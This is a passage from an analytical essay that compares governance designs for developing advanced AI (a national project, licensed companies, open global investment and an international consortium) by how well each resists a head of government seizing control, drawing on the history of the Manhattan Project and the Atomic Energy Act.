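3. A civilian board of technical experts has legal power to approve or reject new training runs and new uses of a model inside the project.
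4. One team audits the project's safety practices, and another estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A separate division follows foreign AI progress and plans for crises.
6. Researchers outside the main project develop ways to verify that countries obey a treaty limiting AI.
7. A plan sets limits on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research and how much authority they may have.

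Most of these measures deal with accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse's report doesn't cover the concentration of power, but several would also help against political abuse. The right to halt a training run gives junior employees a way to refuse, and the dissent procedure could let them report illegal orders if Congress extended it beyond safety. The limits on automated research would make it harder for a director to replace his staff with AI that obeys only him. The president can stop a training run alone but can't approve one, which is a sensible division of power.

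The board would be the most important check. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling its appointments on two nuclear safety bodies. The president nominates each body's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. She also wants a supermajority for the biggest decisions. If that meant two-thirds, four of the five members would have to agree, so the president's party couldn't approve a powerful new model without a vote from outside the party. But after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss members of this board too.

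The board would also have little say over what officials do with a safe model. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, partly so that it doesn't become too powerful itself. If a president used an approved model to plan lawsuits against his opponents, the board might have no grounds to intervene. Congress would need to give another body authority over political and domestic uses.

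Her crisis planners would prepare for an "internal coup" by people inside the project, perhaps by planning an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Such measures could stop a disloyal director, but they would be much less useful against a president, who commands the armed forces and the Defense Department, where the planners might work.

### Four designs compared

The alternatives to a national project divide control differently. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that several companies could continue to compete but would need a central body's permission to train significantly more capable AI. Under the model in Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), people and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AI companies, which the host government would regulate but promise not to seize. Forethought's *What an international project to develop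 AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a consortium modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up to build a global satellite network. The consortium's nine founding members would be democracies, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany.

| | National project | Licensed companies | Open global investment | International consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a training run? | The project's leaders, with the board's approval if Congress requires it | Each company, with a regulator's approval | The company, within the host country's rules | The member governments, though the US could probably decide alone |
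| Who sees the most capable model? | Cleared staff and senior officials | Each company's staff and any outside evaluators | The company's staff and any officials placed there | The contractor's staff and the consortium's officials |
| Who can stop it? | The president, the board and, briefly, technical staff | The company or the regulator | The company, the host government and perhaps a group of foreign governments | The member governments, with kill switches for the founders |
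| What if the head of government wants it for himself? | He can replace the leaders who refuse | He has to persuade or coerce several companies | He has to break promises to powerful investors | He needs the support of other founders or has to seize the data centres |

The designs differ most clearly on the last question. In a national project, a president who wanted the AI for himself would already be in charge of the people who ran it. He would need their cooperation, but not a new law, a contract or a purchase.

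If several companies were developing AI, the president would have to deal with people who have their own lawyers, money and computers. Regulators could also keep the companies' models close in capability. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leading company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Companies with nearly equal models could help expose a rival that had secretly agreed to serve the president. But licensing would also give the president a way to threaten companies. A company that refused an improper request might wait a very long time for permission to train its next model. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will sometimes use one legal power to punish a company for refusing something else.

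Bostrom relies on property rights. Many influential people would lose money if a president seized an AI company whose shareholders included senators, pension funds and foreign governments. He also suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries sent regular signals, so several countries could shut them down together, but not one alone. An American president might well refuse to let foreign governments hold such keys.

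Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population. He compares the designs using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same share) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of about 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal stake, and 0.90 to 0.92 for existing stock ownership.

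This comparison is more informative about profits than about power. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and some founders' shares carry 1,000. If the founders owned 1 percent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else owned ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely. But a company could adopt his model and still leave a few people in control.

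He also expects that very fast progress would require officials to work closely with the company, perhaps from inside it. The closer they worked together, the less the company could check the government's power. A leader whose AI could replace workers and taxpayers might care less about upsetting investors.

The consortium would have the strongest formal protection against a single head of government. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could win most decisions alone. But to release a model's weights, deploy it or change its basic values, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The consortium would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so a US president couldn't get them by dismissing an American official. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches.

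A US president could still send soldiers to the half of the data centres in the United States. The consortium's other members would have to notice in time and dare to use the kill switches against a country that many of them depend on for defence. Forethought acknowledges that a consortium could be slow and harder to secure. The US government would also have to agree to these limits first, and it is least likely to do so when it thinks it is winning.

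### The atomic bomb and civilian control

Harris and Harris warn that if a superintelligence project concentrated too much power, this couldn't be corrected afterwards. The history of the atomic bomb seems to contradict them. From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project with very little outside oversight. As Bostrom notes, only a few congressional leaders knew about it, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death. Truman had come close to discovering it in 1943, while leading a Senate investigation into military spending. He asked about a mysterious plant in Washington state, but stopped when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to.

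Manhattan Project employees had little influence over how the government used the bomb. In 1945 Stimson set up the civilian Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Four physicists advised the committee but weren't full members, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites their exclusion from full membership as a mistake to avoid. That July, 70 scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless surrender terms had first been made public and Japan had rejected them. Truman didn't see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

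Congress nevertheless took the project away from the Army within a year of the war's end. The War Department had backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency, but scientists campaigned against it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, five civilian commissioners took over the work. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, and they had to keep a new joint committee of Congress fully informed. So it's possible to impose civilian oversight on a secret government project after it has succeeded.

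But the Act didn't limit the president much. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of the commissioners agreed, but Truman ordered the programme anyway. Civilian control didn't end the secrecy either. Doctors working for the atomic programme injected patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, mostly without telling them what it was. The commission concealed the experiments, and most Americans heard about them only in the 1990s. The commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, a conflict that helped persuade Congress to split it up in 1974.

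The bomb was also easier to bring under civilian control than AI would be. Truman couldn't use it to read citizens' letters, write lawsuits or replace officials. He still needed Congress to fund it and scientists to improve it, and many of the scientists were eager to return to their universities. An AI project could reduce a leader's dependence on all these people while Congress was still debating a bill. The precedent is therefore encouraging only if legislators act while the project still needs people who can refuse to cooperate.

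### The real disagreement

Supporters and critics of centralisation mostly agree that it would create a dangerous amount of power. Harris and Harris write that the checks American democracy depends on "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". But they expect the worst concentration of power if China develops superintelligence first, and they think the risks of theft and loss of control are urgent enough to justify preparing a national project despite the danger.

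The case for a single project therefore depends largely on which disaster seems more likely. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a project that can stop. But they would also have to believe that the project would actually stop, even though it may exist because of fear of China.

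The two sides also disagree about what governments can do well. Davidson and Hadshar admit that a well-run project and well-regulated companies both depend on a government that does its job. Critics who think officials would abuse a national project therefore have to explain why the same officials would license private companies fairly. Supporters face a similar problem if they think officials are too weak to regulate five companies, because those officials would have to manage a project larger than any of the five.

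People's protection against a bad government would depend on who controlled advanced AI. If several companies had it, some might still resist, expose what officials were doing or help the opposition. With a national project, the public would have to rely on the project's staff and rules for protection. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a powerful project from ignoring those rules. Harris and Harris want the checks in place before anyone needs them, and Hastings-Woodhouse would give some of them the force of law. Neither report explains how these checks would survive a president who dismissed the people enforcing them.
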